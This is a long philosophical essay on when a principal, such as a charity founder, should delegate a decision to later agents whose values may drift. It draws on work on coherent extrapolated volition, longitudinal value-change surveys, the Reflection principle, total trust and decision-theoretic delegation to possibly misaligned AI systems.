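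Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not what Fred wants in the relevant sense. That seems right, but knowing more facts isn't enough to reach that conclusion. The procedure also has to favour Fred's wish to be a better person over his wish to see Steve dead.

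Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong in predicting what someone would want. *Spread* is unpredictability about which of several things the person would end up wanting. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once he heard the explanation, would need a long education before agreeing with a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

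The system would need more agreement to do something than to prevent something. Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. The system should not urge people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it might well stop them from destroying the cheesecake they had. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the system should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

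Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for human delegates. He says a helpful person should act on a guess about what a friend would want only if the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. Under that limit, the founder's trustees could act only on changes she would readily accept, but the moral learning she hopes for may involve changes she would accept only after years of argument.

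The programmers might want to check the result before committing to it, but Yudkowsky doubts whether they should have a veto. He imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. He expects that something about a good future would horrify people today too. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he leaves open whether this is necessary. He weighs the case for trusting the procedure against a general rule of not trusting anything until one sees that it works better than oneself. If the founder could read the minutes of her trustees' meeting in advance and was horrified, her horror would be some evidence of drift, but much weaker evidence than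 she would naturally think.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point that could be rewritten or replaced according to humanity's idealised wishes. This makes mistakes in the first version less harmful, provided that version works well enough to detect them. He also grants that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky would accept several endpoints as long as each was a good place to live. This is reasonable, but it requires the programmers to judge beforehand what counts as a good place to live.

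### Three tests for learning

A principal cannot observe directly whether a change of values is moral learning or drift, so she needs some indirect way to tell.

One possible test of whether a change of values counts as learning is whether it came about through reasons and evidence. This test rules out changes caused by bribes or head injuries, but a trustee could pass it after twenty years of reading only briefings from an egg producers' association. Suppose every briefing is accurate and she draws sensible conclusions from each. She ends up sure that hens do well in cages and need no more concern than they get, because nobody sent her the contrary evidence. If hens matter, her values have drifted, even though she responded to reasons throughout.

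Under a more demanding test, a change of values counts as learning only if the best explanation of the change includes the correctness of the new view. Chemists came to believe in oxygen partly because oxygen exists. If people came to condemn slavery partly because slavery is wrong, they were responding to the truth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that many countries abolished slave trading and ownership because Britain pressured them. In those countries, British power may be enough to explain the change without appealing to the wrongness of slavery. Where people's convictions later followed the law, their values still improved, so a clear case of moral improvement fails the test. The test is also of no use to subjectivists, who think there is no independent correctness that could explain the change.

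The remaining test is whether the earlier agent would endorse the process. It suits subjectivists best, and a founder can apply it in advance by writing the process into her deed. Suppose she distrusts animal advocates and forbids her trustees to read anything they write. The trustees comply and grow more certain that hens do not matter. She would approve of every step, but if hens do matter, or if reading the advocates' work would have changed her mind, the trustees' change is drift. The test can also rule out real improvement. A slaveholder who had to live and work among free black people might lose his contempt for them through an experience he would have refused.

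A change is more plausibly learning if it passes all three tests rather than one, since the tests fail in different circumstances. But the founder can do little about the second test in advance. Her trustees will believe that their new views are correct whether they have learned or drifted, and they will explain the change accordingly. She can, however, influence which evidence reaches them and how they deliberate.

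### Whether reflection leads to the same place

If careful people with different starting points would converge on the same values, the founder would not need to worry much about who her trustees were or which procedure they used. Evolution gives her some reason to doubt that they would converge. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has shaped people's basic evaluative attitudes, such as their concern for their own children, and that this leaves realists with a dilemma. If selection was unrelated to moral truth, the attitudes it produced would be accurate only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, biologists have a better explanation, which is that these attitudes helped people survive and reproduce whether or not they were true.

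Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. For a realist, her argument suggests that the trustees will share the founder's biases, and that fifty years of reasoning from biased premises may not remove them.

Michael Huemer replied in 2016 with evidence from history. Over several centuries, many societies have become more liberal about slavery, torture, the status of women and democracy. He thinks evolved biases and local culture explain this poorly, because very different cultures have changed in a similar direction, often against group loyalties that evolution would favour. In his view, the best explanation is that people have gradually corrected their biases and moved towards moral truths. If he is right, the founder has an empirical reason to expect later trustees to know more about morality.

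MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that prevailing views on many of these issues have improved, but they give three other explanations for the convergence. A single wave of liberal ideas may have spread, and different ideas could have spread instead if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may reward liberal values, in which case the trend might end once human labour has no economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may have given countries reasons to conform. None of these explanations gives reason to expect that values will keep improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people today are products of the process they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of the result.

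These explanations weaken Huemer's argument without refuting it, because he could say that liberal values spread partly through trade and industry and are also true. Huemer's critics also point out that much past progress came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and organised. This matters more for the endowment, because hens cannot do any of these things. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. The past century therefore offers little sign of the trend Huemer relies on when it comes to the question the founder wants to delegate.

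Present agreement is also a poor guide to whether people will agree later. People with very different moral views all want health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that agreement to break down once people have plenty of these things and can pursue what they value for its own sake. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might look nothing like one that satisfies as many preferences as possible. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

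Advanced AI could make everyone far more able to reflect and could resolve many disagreements that come from factual mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse still doubt that people would converge, because they would start from different values and reflect in different ways. Many would want advice only within limits, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. A founder who appoints trustees because they agree with her sets a similar limit.

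Two people who both became classical utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences contain the most happiness, and so about how to use almost all the resources of the future. If moral realism is false, MacAskill and Moorhouse see nothing that would lead both people to pick the same answer from an enormous range. If realism is true, they expect the correct moral view to seem strange to most people, who might therefore come to believe it but lack the motivation to act on it.

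However, their standard is very demanding, because they ask whether humanity would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value a future could contain. They have argued that only a narrow range of futures would achieve that much. The founder needs much less agreement, because her trustees only have to compare two projects. People who disagree about the ideal use of a galaxy may still agree that a hen should be able to spread her wings.

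When people can't agree, trade may help. If one group wants an ordinary pleasant society and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trustees who disagree could likewise split the endowment. But trade helps the founder only if at least one trustee still holds the correct values, or values the founder would have accepted on reflection.

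### Expecting a moral revolution

A founder who looks at history may be sure that moral opinion will change a great deal in fifty years but not know whether it will improve. Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, ask how expecting such change should affect present moral views. They identify eight possible responses without defending any, and examine how each depends on whether it concerns action or belief, whether people are certain about the coming change, and which ethical and metaethical assumptions it needs.

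These distinctions matter for delegation because the same forecast can support opposite decisions. Some responses favour acting now on the morality of the future. Danaher notes that American judges have sometimes made decisions out of a desire to be on the "right side of history", and that people who doubt the current moral outlook may want to adopt the future one early. This makes sense only for someone who can predict the change and has reason to think it will be progress. If the founder is confident that her trustees will conclude through learning that hens matter, she should raise her own credence today, and she may then have no reason to wait.

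Other responses favour protecting present values. Danaher points out that people convinced that present values are correct should also study how values might change, because they will want to guard against it. A founder with this conviction would decide now or bind her trustees tightly. A subjectivist might do the same without thinking her values correct, simply because they are hers.

Delegation suits a founder who expects people to learn but cannot predict what they will learn. If she already knew, she could act on it herself, and if she expected their values only to drift, she would gain nothing by waiting. Her uncertainty also gives her a reason to influence what her trustees believe without trying to dictate it. She can pay for research on animal minds, or leave them a record of the arguments that troubled her.

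### Human and artificial descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI systems with alien values apply a double standard. Future humans will also have values very different from today's, just as today's differ from those of earlier generations. He argues that if this is tolerable in human descendants, it is not a special objection to artificial ones. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) discusses Hanson's charge that writers on AI risk treat AIs as an alien "other" and seek too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of the critique implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

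Carlsmith thinks the discomfort grows if one takes seriously a common argument for fearing AI, that an agent with slightly wrong values and enormous power would leave almost nothing of worth. The argument applies to humans too. Other people also have slightly different values, and with enough power and time to reflect, they or even a later version of the founder herself might create a future that the founder would regard as nearly worthless. Anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why humans deserve more trust than AIs, or else distrust nearly everyone.

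Human descendants may deserve more trust, at least at first, because they will inherit much of the psychology that produced the founder's values and grow up among people with similar values. A subjectivist can count this as evidence that their conclusions will resemble the ones she would have reached. A realist who takes Street's argument seriously should be less impressed, since the descendants also inherit the biases. The advantage may also shrink if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, some people eventually upload their minds and modify themselves into very different forms.

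People who accept all this may still disagree about what they want. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view with the idea of a "worthy successor". On the first view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if they reflected carefully and did nothing offensive. On the second, a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today. Someone who holds the first view wants human beings to make the decisions, and improving an AI system's moral judgement would not give her that, even if the system arrived at its values by learning.

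## What is known about how values change

On the earlier figures, a founder who leaves her decision to trustees for fifty years can accept a total risk of harmful drift of about 13.5 per cent, or 0.3 per cent a year. To judge whether her trustees will stay below that limit, she needs some idea of how often people's values change. Psychologists and sociologists have measured this in several ways, but to answer different questions from hers, so she has to adapt their results before using them.

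### How well people predict their own changes

She might start by asking candidates how much they expect their values to change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives her a reason to discount the answers. The researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and asked them to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared the forecasts of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both described the same decade of life. The older group remembered more change than the younger group forecast. The gap was smaller at older ages but remained among people over fifty.

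Either poor forecasts or poor memories could produce this gap. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore looked at an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The correlation, which is higher when people change less, was 0.52 between the two real measurements, 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People seemed to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change. But this check covers only personality, and Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the study of values did not address the problem of memory.

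Jarrett also notes that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. A trustee might rate the importance of animal welfare at 5 out of 9 and think she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7 in ten years. Her best forecast is 5, so a researcher would record that she predicts no change, although she is certain that she will move by two points. Berreby reports that Jordan Ellenberg raised a similar objection to the part of the research on tastes in food, music and other things. If each of five tastes has a 30 per cent chance of changing, "no change" is the best guess for each one, yet there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap between reported and predicted change remained, but the question was not about values.

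It would be better to follow the same people over time. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) did this with two groups of American students. One group of 155 answered questions a year apart, and another of 203 did so four months apart, before and after graduating. Across measures of personality, values and general knowledge, people changed more than they had predicted. They also changed more than they later remembered, which casts some doubt on the memories in the earlier study.

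Part of this result may be noise. People who answer the same question months apart give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed, while a forecast made in the same sitting as the present rating contains much less of this noise. The one measure that did not fit the general pattern, a ten-item personality scale, was also more reliable than the five-item scale, with a correlation of 0.92 between answers two weeks apart, compared with 0.80.

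Molouki and colleagues also found that people foresaw improvements and overlooked declines. But the researchers counted a higher rating as an improvement because a separate group of 100 people had said they would be pleased by an increase in nine of the ten values. Those nine include power and hedonism, so a student who came to care more about power would count as having improved.

For most of their measures, about as many students went up as went down, and the average hardly moved. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, make a similar point about thirty years of American data on life satisfaction. Two critics had looked at averages and concluded that most people either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues reanalysed the data person by person and found that people underestimated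 how much they would change, even though the national average was fairly stable. Satisfaction is not a value, but the difference between individual and average change matters to a founder. If she appoints a single trustee, she is exposed to any change in that person's values, whereas on a large board some of the changes may cancel out.

### Lasting and passing changes

A trustee who gives a new answer this year may go back to her old one next year. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to separate lasting changes from passing ones. They examined answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times each over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

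They compared two models. In the active updating model, each change becomes a person's new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed baseline, and events push their answers away from it only for a while. Write y₁, y₂ and y₃ for a person's answers at the three interviews. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two. If people only fluctuate around a baseline, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes persist, the second answer predicts the last one better than the first does, and φ rises towards 1.

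They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, about 40 per cent. For most of the others, φ was not far above 0.5. They estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change over two years on most questions, and at most 5 per cent on any question.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes were noise, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably higher, because some of those who really changed would also be among the 129. If the rest of the 257 had an even chance of returning to their first answer, then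 37 people, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, changed for good.

Answers changed most lastingly on questions about confidence in the executive branch, confidence in banks, and whether the respondent could find a good job. A new president took office and a recession began during the study, so people may have applied the same standards to new facts. Behaviour that others can see and reinforce, such as going to church, also changed more lastingly than private opinions.

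These results are encouraging for a founder who fears drift, but the method has limitations. If everyone's values move in the same direction at once, the shift appears in the constant α and not in φ. Measurement error biases φ towards 0.5. Four years is also a short time compared with fifty.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method, treating each question in each group of respondents as a separate case. Of 536 cases, 71 per cent fitted the settled model better and 16 per cent fitted the updating model better. Only three questions, about reading newspapers, keeping a gun at home and going to bars, fitted the updating model better in every group. Vaisey and Kiley caution that neither method can measure what proportion of people make lasting changes, so the figure of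 1 per cent is a rough indication.

Surveys that follow people for longer do find lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, tries to reconcile the two kinds of study and finds strong evidence that people's attitudes and values change persistently over their lives, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. If Lersch is right, the founder should probably worry less about how a trustee's values will change and more about whom she appoints.

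### New people in place of old ones

Opinion in a society can change a great deal even if its members rarely change their minds. Kiley and Vaisey recount that in a 1972 survey, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place, can account for part of such a change.

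In a hypothetical country, 30 per cent of today's adults think hens matter a great deal, and 70 per cent of each new generation will. If 2 per cent of the present adults die each year and the same number of young people replace them, the new generation makes up 40 per cent of adults after twenty years. The share who think hens matter a great deal is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. After fifty years it is 70 per cent.

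Kiley and Vaisey think that much cultural change happens in this way, and their results on age give some support. On 22 questions, younger and older adults differed fairly consistently in how much lasting change they showed, and on 14 of these the younger adults changed more. On general political outlook and on whether most people can be trusted, all signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. But on 86 other questions, there was some lasting change and no consistent difference by age.

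The balance between individual change and cohort replacement also depends on the issue. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change within individuals, during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana rose too, but Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that the rise came mainly from cohort replacement.

Researchers cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of generation by comparing people of different ages at about the same time. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* reports on an online survey of the values of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75, which ran from 2017 to 2023. If the older respondents cared more about tradition, for instance, they might have started to care about it as they aged or have cared about it since childhood. A founder choosing a young trustee would want to know which,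 because she should expect the trustee to become more attached to tradition only in the first case.

The evidence that adults' values are fairly stable is therefore most useful to a principal who is delegating to her future self, or to people she has chosen who will decide within a few years. It is much less useful for predicting the values of a board in fifty years' time. A trustee appointed at 45 would be 95 by then, so even if none of the first trustees ever changed their minds, the decision would fall to people who grew up in a different moral climate. Trustees who choose their own successors may slow this change by picking people who think as they do, but they have to pick from the generations alive at the time.

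### Moral revolutions

The change over fifty years may also be larger than anything a four-year survey could detect. Philosophers call a radical change in a whole community's moral outlook a moral revolution. Common examples are the abolition of slavery and the end of duelling. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, reviews the main accounts, several of which require a change in both attitudes and conduct. It also cites Allen Buchanan's view that there has been a revolution in how people see animals, because believing that animals have moral standing changes which beings morality is about. If he is right, the founder's question about hens is part of a revolution that has already begun.

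Robert Baker uses the word "revolution" only for changes that dissidents bring about on purpose by replacing one moral framework with another. He calls a deliberate change within the existing framework "reform", and a change that nobody campaigned for "drift". (Baker's "drift" may be for the better, so it is not the same as value drift.) Other writers count unplanned changes as revolutions too. Kwame Anthony Appiah, for example, treats the end of duelling as a revolution but does not present it as the result of anyone's plan.

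Writers on moral revolutions also disagree about speed. Appiah describes a revolution as "a large change in a small time", while Baker notes that generations may pass between a new moral idea and a change in how a community behaves. Klenk and colleagues suggest that both can be right, since a revolution can build up slowly and still change behaviour suddenly. For a founder, forty years of little change would therefore be weak evidence that the next ten will also bring little change.

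Technology has contributed to some of these changes. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) study four cases. One is duelling, which British gentlemen used to defend their honour and which had died out by the middle of the nineteenth century. Appiah argues that duelling lost its connection with honour partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up, so it no longer marked out the aristocracy. Hopster and colleagues propose that pistols contributed to this spread. One reason may be that a pistol takes less training than a sword.

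Hopster and colleagues' other cases are the contraceptive pill and the sexual revolution, a change connected with pork that they consider arguably still in the making, and the distant effects of the plough. They do not think that technology determines morality, since each case has many other causes. But technology can stabilise or unsettle a moral system, and it can make morally important things easier or harder to see. Farmed animals seem to illustrate both effects on visibility, since large enclosed sheds keep hens out of sight and small cameras let people film them.

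Values can also appear, disappear or change their meaning. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) gives the example of sustainability, which people clearly articulated as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Privacy used to be mainly about physical space and is now largely about information. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s. A founder who asked her trustees in 1950 to report any change in their values would probably not have included sustainability in the list of values to track.

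It is hard to estimate a rate of moral change from this history because philosophers choose to study revolutions that happened and have no comparable list of moral campaigns that failed. Klenk and colleagues also quote Philip Kitcher's remark that some of the best-known revolutions "could also easily have gone otherwise".

### Turning a rate into a probability

If a person has the same probability r of abandoning a value each year, and never returns to it, the probability that she still holds it after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. At 5 per cent a year, the probability after twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Small differences in the yearly rate become large over fifty years:

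| Yearly chance of abandoning the value | Still hold it after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

The result depends heavily on what the principal counts as abandoning a value. In the abortion example, 11 per cent of people gave a different answer after two years. If she treated every new answer as a permanent change of view, she would conclude that 30 per cent of people keep their view for twenty years. If she counted only the 37 people who seem to have changed for good, the figure would be 85 per cent.

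Counting the people who leave a group with strong moral commitments would give a principal a poor measure of how often values change. Some small data sets of this kind come from members of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. People may leave because they have children, burn out or move to a town with no local group. Some may still care about the same things but think the group is going about them badly. Others may stay for their friends or jobs long after they have stopped believing in the cause. Kiley and Vaisey give a similar explanation for why churchgoing tends to persist: people who start attending make friends there. People who leave are also harder to trace, so surveys will miss some of them.

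The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, even for a single value in a single group, because people differ in how firmly they hold their values. Suppose half of a group will never abandon a value and each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning it each year. In the first year 5 per cent of the group abandon it, as in the last row of the table. The rate then falls because the less committed leave early. After twenty years 56 per cent still hold the value, compared with 36 per cent at a constant rate, and after fifty years the figures are 50 and 8 per cent. The decline also slows if people return to the value. If everyone holds it at first, holders have a 5 per cent yearly chance of abandoning it, and those who have abandoned it have a 5 per cent yearly chance of returning, then 56 per cent hold it after twenty years.

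Events can have the opposite effect on the rate. Vaisey and Kiley note that some opinions probably change suddenly and durably around elections or crises. Such events also affect many people at once, so the members of a board may change together. Suppose each of five trustees has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning the founder's concerns. If they change independently, the chance that a majority will abandon them is only about 6 per cent. If they all respond to the same events in the same way, it is 20 per cent. The founder's limit is 13.5 per cent, so whether she should delegate depends on how likely her trustees are to change together.

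Since nobody can predict which changes will happen, Hopster recommends mapping a range of realistic futures and paying particular attention to the harmful ones. In the endowment case, the founder can do this by giving each possible rate a credence. If she has credence 0.75 in a yearly risk of harmful drift of 0.1 per cent, and 0.25 in a risk of 1 per cent, the total risk over fifty years is

0.75 × 0.049 + 0.25 × 0.395 = 0.135

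This puts her almost exactly at the break-even point. Nearly three-quarters of the risk comes from the possibility she thinks less likely, so she would gain more from finding out whether that possibility is real than from refining her estimate of the lower rate.

### Why the amount of change is not enough

In all of these rates, a trustee who learned that hens matter would count the same as one who stopped caring about them through indifference. Kiley and Vaisey say that "updating" in their model means moving to a new baseline for any reason, with or without better information. The founder needs separate estimates of how often her trustees will learn and how often they will drift, but a survey of how many people changed measures only the two combined.

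People cannot distinguish moral progress from drift by hindsight. Appiah observes that after a moral revolution, people look back and wonder what they were thinking. People whose values had drifted would probably do the same.

A low rate of change also has a drawback. Given the founder's credences, trustees who were right 85 per cent of the time would choose Project Y with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.43, although she would choose X today. But if she appoints people who already favour X, and adults over 30 rarely make lasting changes to views of this kind, her trustees will probably choose X whatever the arguments. They would be unlikely to betray her values, but she would probably have waited fifty years for the same decision she would make today.

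## Testing whether an agent can be trusted with a decision

A founder who knows how often people change their values still does not know whether to trust them after they change. To help decide, she can ask how she would react today if she learned what a later agent was going to think. Philosophers first developed this kind of test for beliefs, with a person's future self as the later agent.

### Treating a future self as an expert

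In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, on which people should treat their future selves as experts. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is a person's credence now, Cr₁ is her credence at some later time, and the vertical line means "on condition that". If she is sure that she will be 70 per cent confident of something tomorrow, she should be 70 per cent confident today. If she thinks her later credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, her credence today should be 0.6. A founder who is sure that in ten years she will have credence 0.8 in theory B, on which farmed animals are what matters, should adopt that credence now and fund Project Y.

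The principle is a bad guide for anyone who expects to reason badly later. Briggs recounts David Christensen's example of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow should not become confident today that she can fly. Maher (1992) makes the same point about opinions a person will form while drunk. The principle also fails for people who expect to forget. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget this meal but remember that he has spaghetti one night in ten. His later credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but he would be foolish to adopt it while he is eating.

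Briggs also describes an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. She expects that studying there would make her 90 per cent confident that God exists. Her enrolment would not be evidence about God's existence. Likewise, a founder may be able to predict that five years on a certain board would turn anyone into a utilitarian, but she would learn only about the board's influence from this, not whether utilitarianism is correct.

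According to van Fraassen (1995), the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. But van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection seemed to apply even to Ulysses. It was a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone could be offered a series of bets that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose a woman has an even chance of taking LSQ. Today she will accept an even bet of 49.5 cents that she will take it. If she does not take it, she loses 49.5 cents. If she does, she wins 49.5 cents but then willingly pays 99 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if she can fly and nothing otherwise, so she still ends up 49.5 cents poorer.

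Briggs replies that such a loss can reveal self-doubt instead of inconsistency. The woman's present opinions are consistent, and she loses money because she correctly expects to be unreliable. Briggs therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, which means that their new credence in any claim will equal their old credence in it conditional on what they have learned. Someone who is nearly certain of this should come close to obeying Reflection.

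This restriction handles the drug and spaghetti examples, but it fits moral learning poorly. People often change their moral views because of an argument, and the standard model of conditionalizing assumes a reasoner who already sees all the logical consequences of her beliefs and so would have nothing to learn from an argument.

### Total trust

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that Reflection also goes wrong when the expert doubts her own expertise. Suppose that either a or b is true, and a principal thinks them equally likely. An expert has credence 0.9 in a if a is true, and 0.8 in b if b is true, so she is closer to the truth than the principal in both cases. The principal should clearly let her decide. But if the principal learns that the expert has credence 0.9 in a, the principal can infer that a is true and so becomes certain of it, whereas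 Reflection requires a credence of 0.9.

Some philosophers amend Reflection so that the principal adopts the opinion the expert would have if the expert learned what their own opinions were. This amendment is too weak. An adviser might always have credence 0.2 in whichever of a and b is true. If he learned that this was his credence in a, he would conclude that a was true. A principal could therefore follow the amended rule and count as deferring to him, even though he would lose every bet he made for her.

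Dorst and colleagues propose that a principal defers to an expert when she would be willing to give the expert power of attorney over any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on her beliefs, which they call total trust. A principal totally trusts an agent if, on learning that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t, for every quantity and every t. In symbols,

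E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where X is any quantity, E(X) is the agent's estimate of it, and E_π is the principal's expectation. Their theorem is that a principal expects to do at least as well by delegating every decision, to an agent who shares her values, exactly when she totally trusts it. They assume a finite number of possibilities and an agent who picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

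A simple example shows why delegation fails without total trust. Suppose a founder's trustees will estimate a project's value at either 100 or 50, and if she learned that their estimate was 100, she would expect the project to be worth only 80. If the trustees can choose between the project and a sure benefit of 90, they will choose the project when their estimate is 100. She would expect that choice to yield only 80, so she would do better to take the 90 herself. Total trust is also enough to make delegation worthwhile, but the proof is longer.

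The condition has to cover quantities because trusting someone on every yes-or-no question is not enough to justify trusting them with a decision. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with three possibilities, to which the principal gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. If she learned that the expert was at least 80 per cent confident of a claim, she would be at least 80 per cent confident of it too, and the same holds for every other claim and level of confidence. But the expert would accept a bet that pays 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. He would accept it whatever his credences turn out to be, but she expects it to lose 0.26.

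Total trust is a weaker requirement than Reflection, since the principal can trust an agent's estimates without copying them. It is still demanding because it covers every subject. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, people rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They define a local version of total trust for a single question, such as the weather. They prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every decision that depends only on that question must have local trust in the agent, and they conjecture that the reverse also holds.

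### When the agent may want something else

Total trust concerns beliefs and assumes shared values. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They write about AI systems, whose values people cannot be sure of, but their mathematics applies to any later agent. They consider how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how well its values fit the principal's, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options it has access to.

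Their theorem gives two conditions that must hold if a principal would delegate every decision to an agent. Both apply after she learns exactly what the agent believes and values and updates her own beliefs accordingly. If she then prefers one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. And if the agent considers one thing more likely than another, she must consider it at least as likely. Her own values stay fixed, so the agent's values can affect her preferences only as evidence of something she already cares about.

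The proof shows how a single disagreement can make it a mistake to delegate every decision. Suppose a founder thinks that if her trustees became utilitarians, they would choose act b where she would prefer act a. She can imagine a choice where a and b have different outcomes only if the trustees have become utilitarians. Delegating that choice would lead to an outcome she considers worse if they have, and would make no difference otherwise.

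This argument assumes that the possible decisions include certain options. For any two acts, there must be a third that has the results of one in some circumstances and the results of the other in the rest. There must also be two outcomes, one better than the other, that the principal could get for certain. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it might choose either of two options it ranks equally, and that both parties maximise expected utility. They grant that AI systems built from neural networks may have inconsistent preferences, but argue that this would make delegating to them even harder.

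The result depends heavily on the assumption about combining acts, and the paper's example of a bet on rain shows what happens without it. A principal has credence 0.5 in rain and will be able to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. An agent with the same values has credence 0.6 or 0.4. She considers him so underconfident that learning his credence was 0.6 would make her certain of rain, and learning it was 0.4 would make her certain of dry weather. At a price of 0.5, she expects him to buy only if it will rain, so delegating is worth 0.25 to her on average, while buying the ticket herself is worth nothing on average. At 0.9 neither would buy, and at 0.3 both would. She does no worse by delegating at any price.

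Yet the two of them would disagree. If she learned that his credence was 0.6, she would want to buy at 0.9 and he would refuse. This disagreement costs her nothing she could have had by deciding alone, because the only tickets on sale are simple ones. It would cost her something if someone offered a ticket at 0.9 that was void unless the agent's credence was 0.6. She would buy that ticket, since it is worth 0.05 to her, and he would not. A principal can therefore delegate a limited class of decisions to an agent she would often disagree with, as long as the class leaves out the decisions where the disagreement would hurt her. (If she can get his credence and still decide for herself, she does better than with either arrangement, so an adviser may be worth more to her than a delegate.)

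### How much difference in values she can afford

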